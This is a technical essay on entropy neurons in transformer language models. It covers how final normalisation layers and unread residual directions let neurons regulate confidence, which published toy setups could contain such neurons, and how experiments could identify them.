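Dial's model had no bias on its output logits, and Dial suggests that adding one would reduce the pressure to form an uncertainty vector, because the bias could store the word frequencies. A bias would also change what an entropy neuron does, since dilution does not shrink the bias. Dilution moves the prediction towards a uniform distribution when there is no bias, but towards the word frequencies when a bias stores them, and the frequencies are the better guess when the context provides little information.

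GPT-2 has no separate output bias, but its final LayerNorm has a learned shift, β, that works in much the same way. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) removed this shift and compared the model's average prediction with word frequencies in its training text. The divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small but only to 0.17 in GPT-2 XL, so larger models seem to store most of their word-frequency information elsewhere.

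Dilution in GPT-2 Small should therefore move predictions towards the token frequencies even if the neuron's own direction has no direct effect on the logits. This may help explain why Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons in that model changed the predictions' distance from the token frequencies more than token-frequency neurons did. An experimenter who looked only at which way the predictions moved would mistake these entropy neurons for token-frequency neurons.

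LLaMA2 7B has neither a bias nor a shift, yet its entropy neurons are among the strongest, so lacking both does not necessarily make a model rely on token-frequency neurons instead. In a synthetic task with equal token frequencies, the issue does not arise, because the uniform distribution is already the right guess and a model needs no bias to reach it.

### When language models use entropy neurons

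For a language model, predicting repeated text is much like noisy copying. When a passage begins to repeat, copying its earlier continuation is usually right, but the repetition can stop at any point. Attention heads called induction heads do this copying by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it.

Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages of web text, each repeated once. Loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second copy, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons they tracked changed substantially. They then capped individual neurons at their average activation from the first copy. Capping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 70%, far more than capping any of the others.

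The entropy in the second copy was already low, so a 70% change is smaller in absolute terms than it sounds. The passages also repeat perfectly, so hedging there can only increase the loss. Natural repeats are a better test of the neuron's function. In 1,000 passages that contained a repeated run of six tokens, the same intervention lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

Another entropy neuron, 2870, fires mainly on the first few tokens of a repeat. Copying is least reliable there, since a second "Mr." in a text may introduce a different person. Together, the two neurons suggest that the model tracks how reliable copying is at different stages of a repeat, rather than simply responding to repetition.

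The neurons also seem to respond to reliability separately from the token, as the data condition requires. When Stolfo and colleagues switched off the main induction head by forcing it to attend to the start of the text, the average activation of neuron 2378 fell from about 9 to 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over many repeats, the activation fell only to about 8. This replacement removes information about the particular token but keeps any general signal that a repeat is under way.

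That signal alone is not enough, because adding the same average output to the first copy, where nothing repeats, hardly activated the neuron. Later layers probably combine it with other evidence. So in GPT-2 Small, the evidence about reliability reaches the last layer after the copying heads have acted. This is one of the situations where an entropy neuron has an advantage over attention.

Tighidet and colleagues repeated their ablation test with false statements on four models besides Phi-1.5. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the false statement in the prompt, with the average for random sets of neurons in brackets.

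| Model | Switched from neither answer | Switched from the learned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

They conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The results support this in four of the five models when the original answer was neither the learned one nor the copied one. When the original answer was the learned one, ablating entropy neurons increased copying more than ablating random neurons in only two models, Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B. It had less effect than ablating random neurons in the other three.

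The overall effects are small, and the evidence for them is stronger in some models than in others. At most 1% of answers changed in any model. The change was larger than that from at least 98% of random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but from only 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 91% in Mistral-7B. The results can also depend heavily on the replacement value. Fixing GPT-2's entropy neurons at their median activations changed 0.2% of answers, while fixing them at their most common values changed 93.8%. The experiment also records which answer a model gives, not how confident it is, so it shows these neurons' side effects better than their main effect.

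*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same connection in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers using documents placed in its prompt. Developers often use the entropy of a model's output to detect made-up answers. The paper argues that entropy is unreliable here because induction heads lower it by copying the right answer but also raise it by activating entropy neurons.

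Their ablations support both halves of this account. They chose correct answers during which the induction heads were most active, then silenced the top five of those heads. Loss and entropy rose more than when they silenced five random heads, so the induction heads were supporting the answers. Silencing the induction heads also typically lowered the entropy neurons' activations in all three models they tested, while silencing random heads hardly changed them. Silencing 30 entropy neurons lowered the output's entropy, while silencing 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

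Kuleshova and colleagues chose these neurons by low LogitVar alone and did not hold the norm's scale fixed, so some of the 30 may work by another mechanism. Still, the result extends the link between copying and hedging from exact repetition to answers that only partly copy their source.

They also built a detector that multiplies the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. They scored it by how often it ranks a made-up answer above a well-supported one, where guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-7B on a set of web search questions, the detector scored 0.72, against 0.65 for the maximum entropy alone. For Mistral-7B on conversational questions, it scored 0.82, against 0.83 for the average entropy alone. The inactivity of the induction heads scored between 0.67 and 0.73 by itself, so the gains do not show that entropy neurons caused the original problem.

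## Which well-known synthetic setups meet the conditions?

Most of the small models that researchers reuse lack something an entropy neuron needs. They may have no final norm, have no ordinary neurons in the last layer, or be trained on data in which a given prediction is always equally reliable. They rarely lack unread directions.

In two widely used tasks, the input fully determines the answer. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies modular addition. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies sparse parity, in which the input is a string of values that are each 1 or −1 and the answer is the product of a few of them.

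Other tasks draw tokens at random. In a Markov chain, the chance of each token depends only on the one before it. *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) trained models on single chains with two tokens. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used a new chain for every sequence, so the model has to infer the chain from the context. In a hidden Markov process, the chance of each token depends on an unseen state that changes over time. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained models on two such processes. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) combined random text with copying.

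Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), predicts moves in the board game Othello. SpamLang, the repeated-token language of Godey and Artzi, is the only one of these tasks with more tokens than coordinates.

| Setup | Output tokens | Width | Final norm | Input and output embeddings | Output bias | Last feed-forward layer | Weight decay | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
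| Modular addition | 113 | 128 | None | Separate | No | 512 neurons | 1 | Certain |
| Sparse parity (main networks) | One score | No residual stream | None | None | – | 10 to 1,000 neurons | – | Certain |
| Fixed Markov chain | One score | 4 to 64 | Probably none | Both tried | Yes | 4 neurons per coordinate | 0.001 | Random |
| In-context Markov chains | 2 or 3 | 16 | None | Separate | No | None | – | Random |
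| Hidden Markov processes | 2 or 3 | 64 | LayerNorm | – | – | 256 neurons | None | Random |
| Mixed bigrams | 65 | 128 | None | Separate, frozen | No | Linear | Yes | Random, but certain after triggers |
| Othello-GPT | 60 | 512 | LayerNorm | – | – | Yes | – | Random legal moves |
| SpamLang | 1,024 to 131,072 | 576 | – | Both tried | – | Yes | 0.01 | Certain after the first token |

A dash marks an unconfirmed setting. The table omits dropout, which may help a large model create unread directions but matters much less where the token count already guarantees them.

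### Tasks that never call for variable confidence

A modular addition model with 113 outputs and a width of 128 has at least 16 unread residual directions, and its trained neurons use far fewer logit directions than they could. Nanda and colleagues found that the model turns the two numbers into angles, adds the angles, and favours the answer whose angle matches. It uses five frequencies, with a sine and a cosine for each, so the effect of all 512 neurons on the logits is close to rank 10. When the researchers kept only the neuron activity that feeds those ten directions, the loss halved.

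The model has no final norm, though, so a neuron that wrote to an unread direction would have no effect on the output. Weight decay would also soon shrink its weights to near zero. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a weight that receives no other updates shrinks a hundredfold in about 4,600 steps, and training lasts 40,000 steps.

Adding a norm would not make hedging useful on this data. At the final loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the model gives all the wrong answers together a probability of about one in four million. It trains on only 30% of the possible sums and does badly on the rest for roughly the first 10,000 steps. Even then, hedging would not lower the training loss, which covers only sums the model has already memorised.

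Sparse parity is a worse fit. Barak and colleagues mainly trained networks whose hidden neurons feed directly into a single score, with no residual stream or normalization layer in between. They also trained a simplified transformer, but it had only two possible answers, so ordinary neurons could easily make any correction.

They report that their results also hold when labels are randomly flipped. But if every label is equally likely to flip, the right confidence is still the same for every input. Some of their runs use hinge loss, which doesn't reward accurate probabilities because it falls to zero once the score passes a fixed margin on the correct side.

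A fixed Markov chain has random targets, but a model trained on it doesn't need to regulate its confidence. In one version, a 0 is followed by another 0 with probability 0.8, and a 1 by another 1 with probability 0.7. The current token determines how confident the model should be, so the model can solve the task by storing two logits. Makkuva and colleagues averaged the weights of five trained models of width 4 and got probabilities of 0.801 and 0.694 for these two transitions.

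In those weights, all 16 neurons wrote along the one direction that the output reads, although a single score leaves three of the four dimensions unread and available. Makkuva and colleagues describe the model as having no layer norm, but their list of parameters includes a final one. Their formula reproduces the learned probabilities without normalization, which suggests that these runs had none.

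They also found that when the chain switches tokens often, a one-layer model with tied embeddings can get stuck predicting the overall token frequencies. In one case, the model predicted a 1 with a probability of about 0.38 whatever the current token was, although the correct probability after a 0 was 0.5. An experimenter looking for hedging could mistake this failure to learn for it.

In SpamLang, only the first token is random. Every later token is certain, so a model needs only a token's position to determine how reliably it can be predicted.

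### Good data in models without a norm

The in-context Markov chains come much closer to rewarding an entropy neuron. Suppose the current token has appeared N times before in the sequence, and token j followed it c times. If there are k tokens and all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate that j comes next is

(c + 1) / (N + k)

With three tokens, a transition seen in one out of one cases gets a probability of 0.50, while one seen in ten out of ten gets 0.85. The most likely token is the same in both cases, but its logit lead over the other tokens should grow from 0.69 to 2.40. The same adjustment applies whichever token leads, so a neuron that responded to a lack of evidence could make it for all of them.

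Edelman and colleagues' model has no entropy neurons because it has two attention layers but no feed-forward layers or norm. Adding both would make an entropy neuron possible, but attention could still adjust the model's confidence without one. Suppose the vocabulary has k tokens, and a head gives one unit of weight to each of the N earlier tokens that followed the current one, and k units to a position that contributes equally to every token. If c of those N tokens are token j, the output for j is exactly (c + 1)/(N + k), since attention weights sum to one.

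This gives a probability where softmax takes a logit, but Edelman and colleagues note that a simple linear rescaling comes close to the best possible loss. With only two or three tokens, a few direct corrections would also be enough. Edelman and colleagues trained on larger alphabets too, where a shared correction would be more useful.

The mixed bigram task has 65 tokens, and one of its versions also rewards variable confidence. The text follows the character statistics of a small Shakespeare corpus, except that each sequence has a few trigger characters, each followed by the same output character every time it appears in that sequence. If the triggers are fixed, the model can learn which characters to copy after. If they change from sequence to sequence, any repeated character might be a trigger, so the model has to adjust its confidence in copying what followed that character earlier.

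Suppose a character has a 10% chance of being a trigger, and a pair starting with it occurs 1% of the time in ordinary text. If output characters are equally likely, seeing the pair once raises the chance that the first character is a trigger to 15%, and seeing it twice in a row raises the chance to 94%. If ordinary text produces the pair 10% of the time instead, seeing it once leaves the chance below 2%.

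The trained models seem to do something like this. Bietti and colleagues found that the models often used the copied character when it was unlikely under the ordinary statistics.

Bietti and colleagues' main model could not use an entropy neuron, because it has no norm and its last feed-forward layer is linear. Its random output embeddings leave at least 64 of its 128 dimensions unread, and training cannot change that because the embeddings are frozen. Bietti and colleagues report similar results when they add components such as LayerNorm and nonlinear feed-forward layers. A variant with both, and with the norm just before the output, would meet every condition and be one of the best published candidates to search for entropy neurons.

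### Hidden Markov processes have too few tokens

Shai and colleagues trained models with a final LayerNorm, a width of 64, and 256 neurons in each feed-forward layer. With three tokens, 61 dimensions remain unread after LayerNorm subtracts the mean. In their main process, Mess3, the same prediction is also more reliable in some contexts than in others.

Mess3 has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. The published transition probabilities imply that it stays in the same state 90% of the time and emits the token matching its current state 85% of the time. The table shows the best prediction after two short contexts.

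| Context | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B, A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

A is the most likely token in both rows, but the model should be less confident in the second context. Dilution could make only part of this change, because it shrinks A's leads over B and C by the same factor. Here the lead over B should shrink by a factor of 4.9 and the lead over C by a factor of 1.5, so the model has to raise B in particular. Ordinary neurons can do that easily, because the logits of three tokens vary in only two dimensions.

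The model may not need a confidence neuron. Shai and colleagues found that the final residual stream linearly represents the ideal belief, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. As evidence accumulates, this belief moves away from one-third for each state, and the published probabilities imply that the best logits grow almost in proportion to that distance. If the stream also contains a large constant offset that the unembedding doesn't read, the length of the belief vector could therefore set the confidence.

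Their measurements fit this explanation. A linear map recovered the belief about equally well before and after the final LayerNorm, with mean squared errors of 0.0004 and 0.0003. If the norm had rescaled the belief by very different amounts in different contexts, a linear map would have been unlikely to fit so closely both before and after it. This is only weak evidence against an entropy neuron, because the map uses all 64 coordinates and could undo some of the rescaling.

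Neurons start with mostly unread output vectors. Without weight decay, nothing steadily shrinks these vectors, so many neurons in these models could look like candidate entropy neurons.

The other process repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a third that equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Once the model has inferred its position in the cycle, it should predict every third bit with certainty. At the other positions it can favor neither 0 nor 1, so it needs no dilution.

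*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) covers a family of Mess3 processes with two parameters. α is the probability that a state emits its own token, and x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. If α is 1, every token reveals the state, and the next token is the same with probability 1 − 2x in every context. If α is 1/3, the tokens reveal nothing about the state. Confidence varies across contexts only at other values of α, so an experimenter can adjust how much a model gains from regulating its confidence. But there are always three tokens, so direct corrections remain easy.

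### Entropy can vary without any use for dilution

Othello-GPT looks like a better candidate. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc. Its width is 512, which leaves more than 450 dimensions that the unembedding does not read. It is an eight-layer GPT that normalizes the residual stream just before the output. The entropy of its predictions also varies widely, because a position may have one legal move or more than a dozen.

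That variation does not require an entropy neuron, at least when each move is chosen at random from the legal ones. The ideal model gives every legal move the same logit and makes every illegal move as unlikely as possible. Entropy then depends on the number of legal moves, not on the logit gap between legal and illegal moves.

Suppose 10 legal moves have equal logits, 8 higher than those of the 50 illegal moves. The illegal moves then have a total probability of 0.17%. If dilution halved the gap, this would rise to 8.4%, and the legal moves would still be equally likely. Dilution would help only if the model's predictions of which moves are legal were unreliable, and they should become more reliable as it learns to track the board. Games between skilled players are a better test, because some positions have an obvious best move and others do not.

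Research on Othello-GPT has focused on how it represents the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the model encodes each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and analyses how it detects empty tiles and flipped pieces. The paper does not list confidence regulation among its findings.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, and LLaMA-2, which uses RMSNorm. Researchers could use these models to compare the two norms on the same games. They would first have to check each model's output vocabulary, because a model that kept its original tens of thousands of tokens would not be guaranteed a null space.

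Some synthetic tasks with larger vocabularies have the same problem as random Othello games. *Probabilistic Transformer* (2022) includes a task with 500 target tokens, where each target is drawn from a distribution that gives 1 to 10 tokens a nonzero probability. At any width below 500, the model would have more tokens than coordinates and would have to learn its unread directions. The entropy varies, but as in Othello, much of that variation comes from how many tokens are possible. The model should always make the impossible tokens as unlikely as it can, but dilution makes them more likely.

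The synthetic experiment in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) uses no network. It draws random distributions over an artificial vocabulary, from nearly uniform to very sparse, and fits a separate vector to each one to test which distributions an output layer can represent. The standard linear output layer doesn't normalize these vectors, so each vector's length can set the confidence.

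### Small vocabularies in real data

Some models trained on real data also have small vocabularies. A byte-level language model reads text as bytes, which have 256 possible values. Proteins are chains of 20 standard amino acids, and DNA has four bases. The table applies these vocabulary sizes to a model with RMSNorm and a width of 1,024, ignoring the few special tokens that most models add.

| Tokens | Number | Unread directions guaranteed | Direct neurons needed to correct every token |
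|---|---|---|---|
| DNA bases | 4 | 1,021 | 3 |
| Amino acids | 20 | 1,005 | 19 |
| Bytes | 256 | 769 | 255 |
| Groups of six DNA bases | 4,096 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Small story vocabulary | 10,000 | 0 | 1,024 |

DNA models that read single bases have the largest null space but the least need for a shared correction, since three neurons could make every possible adjustment to the output distribution. Byte-level models are the most promising of these groups because they have a large exact null space and would need 255 neurons to make every adjustment directly.

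Their data also make variable confidence useful. The next byte is often nearly certain in the middle of a long word and hard to guess at the start of a new one. DNA resembles a noisy copying task, because genomes contain many repeated stretches that mutations have altered. In proteins, some positions tolerate almost no change, while others vary freely between related species.

The architecture still needs checking in each case. ByT5, Google's byte-level version of T5, applies an RMSNorm just before its output, and even its smallest version has a width of 1,472, so it fits the mechanism well. ESM-2, Meta's protein model, passes its final residual vector through another nonlinear layer and a LayerNorm before it scores the amino acids. The usual tests would need to include that extra layer, because neurons in the last transformer layer affect the output through it as well as through the norm.

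Small story models are a different kind of intermediate case. The TinyStories models that Kanavalau and colleagues trained use ordinary English, but with a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens. At a width of 512, that would be about 20 tokens per coordinate, the same as in Phi-2. Such a model has no guaranteed null space and would have to learn one, as a large model does, but it takes little enough compute to train many times.

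Stolfo and colleagues and the groups that followed them looked for entropy neurons in ordinary language models, with vocabularies of 32,000 tokens or more. Their results do not show whether byte-level, protein, DNA or story models contain any. The toy-model researchers were studying other things, such as attention patterns, Fourier features and belief geometry. They could easily have missed a neuron that barely changes the top answer, so the lack of reports is not evidence that their toy models have no entropy neurons.

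### What each group lacks

The component most often missing from the toy models is the final norm. Four of the eight setups have none in their main form, and a fifth probably has none. Researchers usually omit it for convenience. Bietti and colleagues explain that its benefits for stable training matter less in small models, and Makkuva and colleagues say that it makes little difference in their setting. Both reasons are sensible for studying induction heads or loss landscapes, but a model without a final norm cannot contain entropy neurons.

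Even with the norm added, modular addition and sparse parity would still give a model no reason to hedge. The in-context chains and the mixed bigrams already have suitable data, so the obstacles are the norm and the missing or linear feed-forward layer. The hidden Markov models have the right architecture but too few tokens to make a shared correction worthwhile. Random Othello games vary the number of good answers, but the mechanism needs variation in how reliable a single answer is. Byte-level models seem to meet every requirement, and small story models lack only the guaranteed null space.

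## How would one recognise an entropy neuron in a small model?

Researchers found GPT-2's entropy neurons by looking for unusual weights, but those weights are common in a small model. When an unembedding has 3 rows and 64 columns, nearly every neuron writes mostly into directions that the unembedding maps to zero, so the same search returns most of the layer.

### Measures that almost every neuron passes

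A random vector in d dimensions has on average k/d of its squared length in any given k-dimensional subspace, so the baseline for the null-space fraction ρ is about √(k/d).

| Model | Unread directions (k) | Width (d) | Typical ρ of a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, narrow cutoff | 12 | 768 | 0.125 |
| GPT-2 Small, wide cutoff | 40 | 768 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 4,096 | 0.15 |
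| 256 byte tokens, RMSNorm | 769 | 1,024 | 0.87 |
| 10 tokens, RMSNorm | 55 | 64 | 0.93 |
| 3 tokens, RMSNorm | 62 | 64 | 0.98 |

The two GPT-2 rows differ because Stolfo and colleagues counted 12 directions as the effective null space, while Tighidet and colleagues counted 40. Values of ρ from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

With the narrow cutoff, the highest ρ among 3,072 random vectors would be only about 0.2, so chance does not explain a GPT-2 neuron that writes almost entirely into those 12 directions. In the three-token model, more than 99% of random vectors have a ρ above 0.9, and about 1% exceed 0.9998. A layer of 256 neurons should therefore contain two or three above 0.9998 before training begins.

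LogitVar does not help much, because with few tokens it measures nearly the same thing. If the V rows of the centred unembedding have equal lengths and equal angles between them, then

LogitVar = (1 − ρ²) / (V − 1)

In the four-coordinate example, the neuron that writes to the second coordinate has a ρ² of 1/3, and the formula gives its LogitVar as 1/3. The two tests are equivalent in such a model, so passing both is no stronger evidence than passing one.

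LogitVar is also unstable over three logits because they can differ from one another in only two independent ways. Among random output vectors of width 64, the middle 90% of LogitVar values span a factor of about 56. For an untrained unembedding of GPT-2 Small's shape, the typical variation is below 1%, because the measure averages over hundreds of dimensions. An extremely low value that would be striking in GPT-2 can therefore easily arise by chance in the toy model.

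A long output vector is an unreliable sign of an entropy neuron even in large models, since Llama-3-8B has entropy neurons with short output vectors. That model's neurons are gated, so multiplying w_in by ten and dividing the output vector by ten would leave its behaviour unchanged. It is more useful to compare the typical size of the neuron's write (the standard deviation of its activation times the length of its output vector) with the length of the residual vector.

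### Other reasons for the scale to change

A neuron may write strongly into an unread direction for reasons unrelated to confidence. A small model has to represent things like position in the sequence or the likely state of a hidden Markov process, and unread directions are a convenient place to store them. Anything stored there lengthens the residual vector and so changes the norm's scale.

Suppose a model performing the ten-digit copying task stores position in unread directions. Its position vectors are as long as the prediction at some positions and 1.5 times as long at others. If the model gives the copied digit a probability of 0.90 at the first group of positions, it gives it about 0.78 at the second. Its confidence then varies with position, although no component has the function of regulating it.

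If the correct probability is 0.90 everywhere, this variation raises the loss by about 0.05 at the affected positions, so there is some pressure during training to even out the lengths. But if copying is less reliable at the later positions, training may keep the longer vectors or lengthen them further. The position embedding would then both store position and regulate confidence, and it would be somewhat arbitrary to call one its purpose and the other a side effect.

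Neurons in the last layer are less ambiguous because they cannot be storing information for later layers or positions. A last-layer neuron that writes a varying amount into an unread direction may be regulating confidence or cancelling information that earlier layers stored there. The write may also be left over from the random initial weights, which is likely in models trained without weight decay.

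An ordinary neuron can look like an entropy neuron if it also writes to unread directions. A neuron that promotes one of three tokens might still have 90% of the squared length of its output weights in those directions, so it also dilutes the prediction whenever it fires. The dilution could be harmless, or other weights could have adapted to it, but in both cases the neuron's main function is to promote a token.

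### Separating a control from a side effect

A quick first test is to replace the normalisation layer's scale with its average over all contexts and measure the change in loss. If the loss barely changes, the model probably gains little from adjusting its confidence through this layer. A large increase is harder to interpret, because fixing the scale also stops the layer from evening out vectors of different lengths.

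The next test compares each neuron's total and direct effects. A large gap between them distinguished entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it may not do so in a toy model. With three tokens and a width of 64, the unembedding responds to a random direction about 0.18 times as strongly as to a vector lying wholly in the readable plane. Rescaling then outweighs the direct push for any write at least half as long as the residual vector, according to the estimate in the section on null spaces, provided the residual vector has no offset along the neuron's direction. Ordinary neurons could therefore also have a large norm-mediated share.

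The choice of replacement activation matters here, as it did in Tighidet and colleagues' tests. In the copying task, a neuron that is either on or off never takes its average value, so an experimenter should also try the values it does take.

Removing only the unread part of a neuron's write separates its two roles more cleanly. Let P be the projection onto the unread directions, with the norm's gains already multiplied into the unembedding, and let n̄ be the neuron's average activation. The residual vector becomes

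x′ = x − (n − n̄) P w

and the norm recomputes its scale. The counterpart removes only the readable part:

x″ = x − (n − n̄)(w − P w)

For an entropy neuron, the first change should alter confidence about as much as a full ablation, and the second should do very little. The second change should have a substantial effect on a token-promoting neuron that has a leftover unread part. This test is easier in small models because their null space is exact, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a cutoff. The experimenter has to subtract the mean from w first if the model uses LayerNorm, but not if it uses RMSNorm.

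The experimenter can also change the scale alone, by leaving the neuron's write in place but dividing by the scale that the vector would have had without it. In the four-coordinate example, dividing (a, 0, 0, 3a) by 0.50a instead of 1.58a returns the first token's probability from 0.639 to 0.965. If this change reproduces the full effect of ablating a neuron, the norm accounts for that effect.

None of these interventions tests whether the model keeps the same answer. Counting how often the top token changes is less informative in a toy task than in a language model, because an ordinary neuron may not change the answer either. In the copying task, the copied digit leads by 2.20 even when the mark is "unreliable", so a neuron's direct effect has to be fairly large to change the answer. The test should compare neurons whose ablation changes entropy by the same amount, and its data should include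 contexts where two tokens are nearly tied.

### Does the neuron respond to uncertainty?

A neuron that writes into an unread direction at random moments could pass every test so far and still be useless. Showing that a neuron regulates confidence also requires showing that it is active when the model should be less certain.

Synthetic data make this much easier to test, because the experimenter knows the correct probabilities. In the ten-digit task, the correct entropy is 0.54 when the mark is "reliable" and 1.79 when it is "unreliable". A neuron that raises entropy should be more active when the mark is "unreliable", by about the same amount for all ten digits. The comparison has to use the correct entropy rather than the model's own, because the neuron's activity affects the model's entropy.

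To distinguish a neuron that regulates confidence from one that stores information, the experimenter needs contexts with the same uncertainty but different stored information. In the hidden Markov process Mess3, the best predictions after A, A and after B, B are equally confident by symmetry, although the two contexts point to different hidden states. A neuron that stores the hidden state should respond differently to these two contexts, while a confidence neuron should respond to them alike but differently to B, A, where the best prediction is less certain. The equivalent test for position is to place the same reliability mark at different points in the sequence.

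A neuron's activation can correlate with uncertainty even if its output is too weak to matter or another component regulates confidence. To test whether the neuron has a causal effect, the experimenter shuffles its activations between contexts that share the same top token. This preserves how often and how strongly the neuron fires but breaks the link between its activation and the prediction's reliability. If the neuron regulates confidence, the loss should rise.

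### Baselines and a planted neuron

A positive control shows whether these tests can find an entropy neuron that is known to be present. The experimenter can take a model that copies digits with fixed confidence, choose an unread direction with no existing offset, and set one last-layer neuron's weights by hand. The neuron activates on the "unreliable" mark and writes 1.73 times the prediction's length along that direction, which lowers the copied digit's probability from 0.9 to the correct 0.5.

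A decoy is just as useful. It is an otherwise identical neuron that fires on a random half of the contexts, regardless of the mark. The table gives the formulas' predictions for both neurons when ablation fixes each one at its average activation.

| Measure | Planted entropy neuron | Random decoy |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1 | 1 |
| LogitVar | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 |
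| Average loss with the neuron active | 1.17 | 1.39 |
| Average loss after ablation | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The decoy has the larger total effect because that measure averages absolute changes in loss, so it counts harmful adjustments as well as helpful ones. Only the signed change distinguishes the two neurons, since ablating the planted neuron raises the loss by 0.11 and ablating the decoy lowers it by 0.11. The last column also shows that shuffling the planted neuron would raise the loss from 1.17 to 1.39.

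Stolfo and colleagues capped the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, neuron 3228 in the last layer, at its average activation. Entropy fell, and the loss rose on incorrect predictions and fell on correct ones. This confirms that the neuron lowers confidence, but it does not show that the neuron fires at the right times, because the decoy would produce the same pattern.

Planting the neuron at a range of strengths would also show how weak a real one could be before the tests missed it. This control cannot show whether training would produce such a neuron.

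Ordinary neurons are another useful baseline if their writes are typically about as large as the candidate's. Otherwise, the comparison may only show that large writes have large effects, a possibility that Gurnee and colleagues did not rule out when they used random neurons. Stolfo and colleagues matched their controls in a similar way when they tested whether induction heads drive entropy neurons. They used comparison heads from the same layers that also attended mostly to the start of the text but did not match repeated passages. For groups of neurons, Tighidet and colleagues drew 100 random sets, each with as many neurons as their entropy-neuron set.

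If the experimenter replaces the candidate neuron's output vector with a random vector of the same length, any remaining effect comes from length alone. The effect should hardly change in a three-token model, where almost any direction has little direct effect on the logits, but it should change a great deal in a model with more tokens than coordinates. Choosing the random vector from within the null space instead tests whether the neuron depends on an existing offset, as an anti-entropy neuron must.

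In a layer of 256 neurons, some may look unusual by chance. Choosing candidates on one set of sequences and testing them on another reduces this risk, as does repeating the search in models trained from different random starting weights. An untrained copy of the network provides a baseline for the weight measures.

### One neuron or many?

All of these tests could fail if the model regulates confidence with a group of neurons rather than a single one. The normalisation layer responds to the total length of the residual vector, so the output is the same whether one neuron or ten supply the part that the unembedding doesn't read.

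Suppose ten neurons contribute equally in the copying task. If they all write in the same direction, each must contribute 0.17 times the prediction's length. If they write in perpendicular directions, their squared lengths add, so each must contribute 0.55 times that length. Removing one neuron raises the copied digit's probability from 0.50 to about 0.54 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time could therefore dismiss all ten.

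Weight decay favours writing along a single direction but does not determine how many neurons write along it. If the neurons use ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, ten copies can replace one neuron, each with its input and output weights divided by √10, without changing the total output or the sum of squared weights. Spreading the writes over ten perpendicular directions would multiply that sum by √10, or about 3.2.

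In GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 raises entropy on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues capped neurons 584 and 2123 on the same kind of text, entropy rose slightly, so those two were lowering it. Ablating neurons with opposite effects as a group could partly cancel those effects, so a small net change would not prove that the individual neurons had no effect.

Work from 2026 makes single neurons a more reasonable place to look than they once seemed. Because individual neurons appeared to mix unrelated concepts, many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained models that break a network's activity into more interpretable features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as those features do. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) goes further, proposing as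 a working hypothesis that most neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Counting them separately matters for gated neurons, because their activations can take either sign and the same neuron might raise entropy with one sign and lower it with the other.

But a neuron with only one role may share that role with many others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, yet making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raises a related concern in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that a neuron with an understandable role may do something different in combination with others.

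Sparsity results are also too coarse to show how many neurons regulate confidence. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the mixture-of-experts layers of a Qwen model, and the loss rose by 2.9%. Silencing GPT-2 Medium's top three entropy neurons changed its loss by only 0.1%, so a model could lose all its entropy neurons without its loss rising by more than 2.9%.

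*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compared 23 open models using the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Nobody has tested whether confidence control follows the same trend. If it does, a single neuron in a toy model might correspond to a group in a large one.

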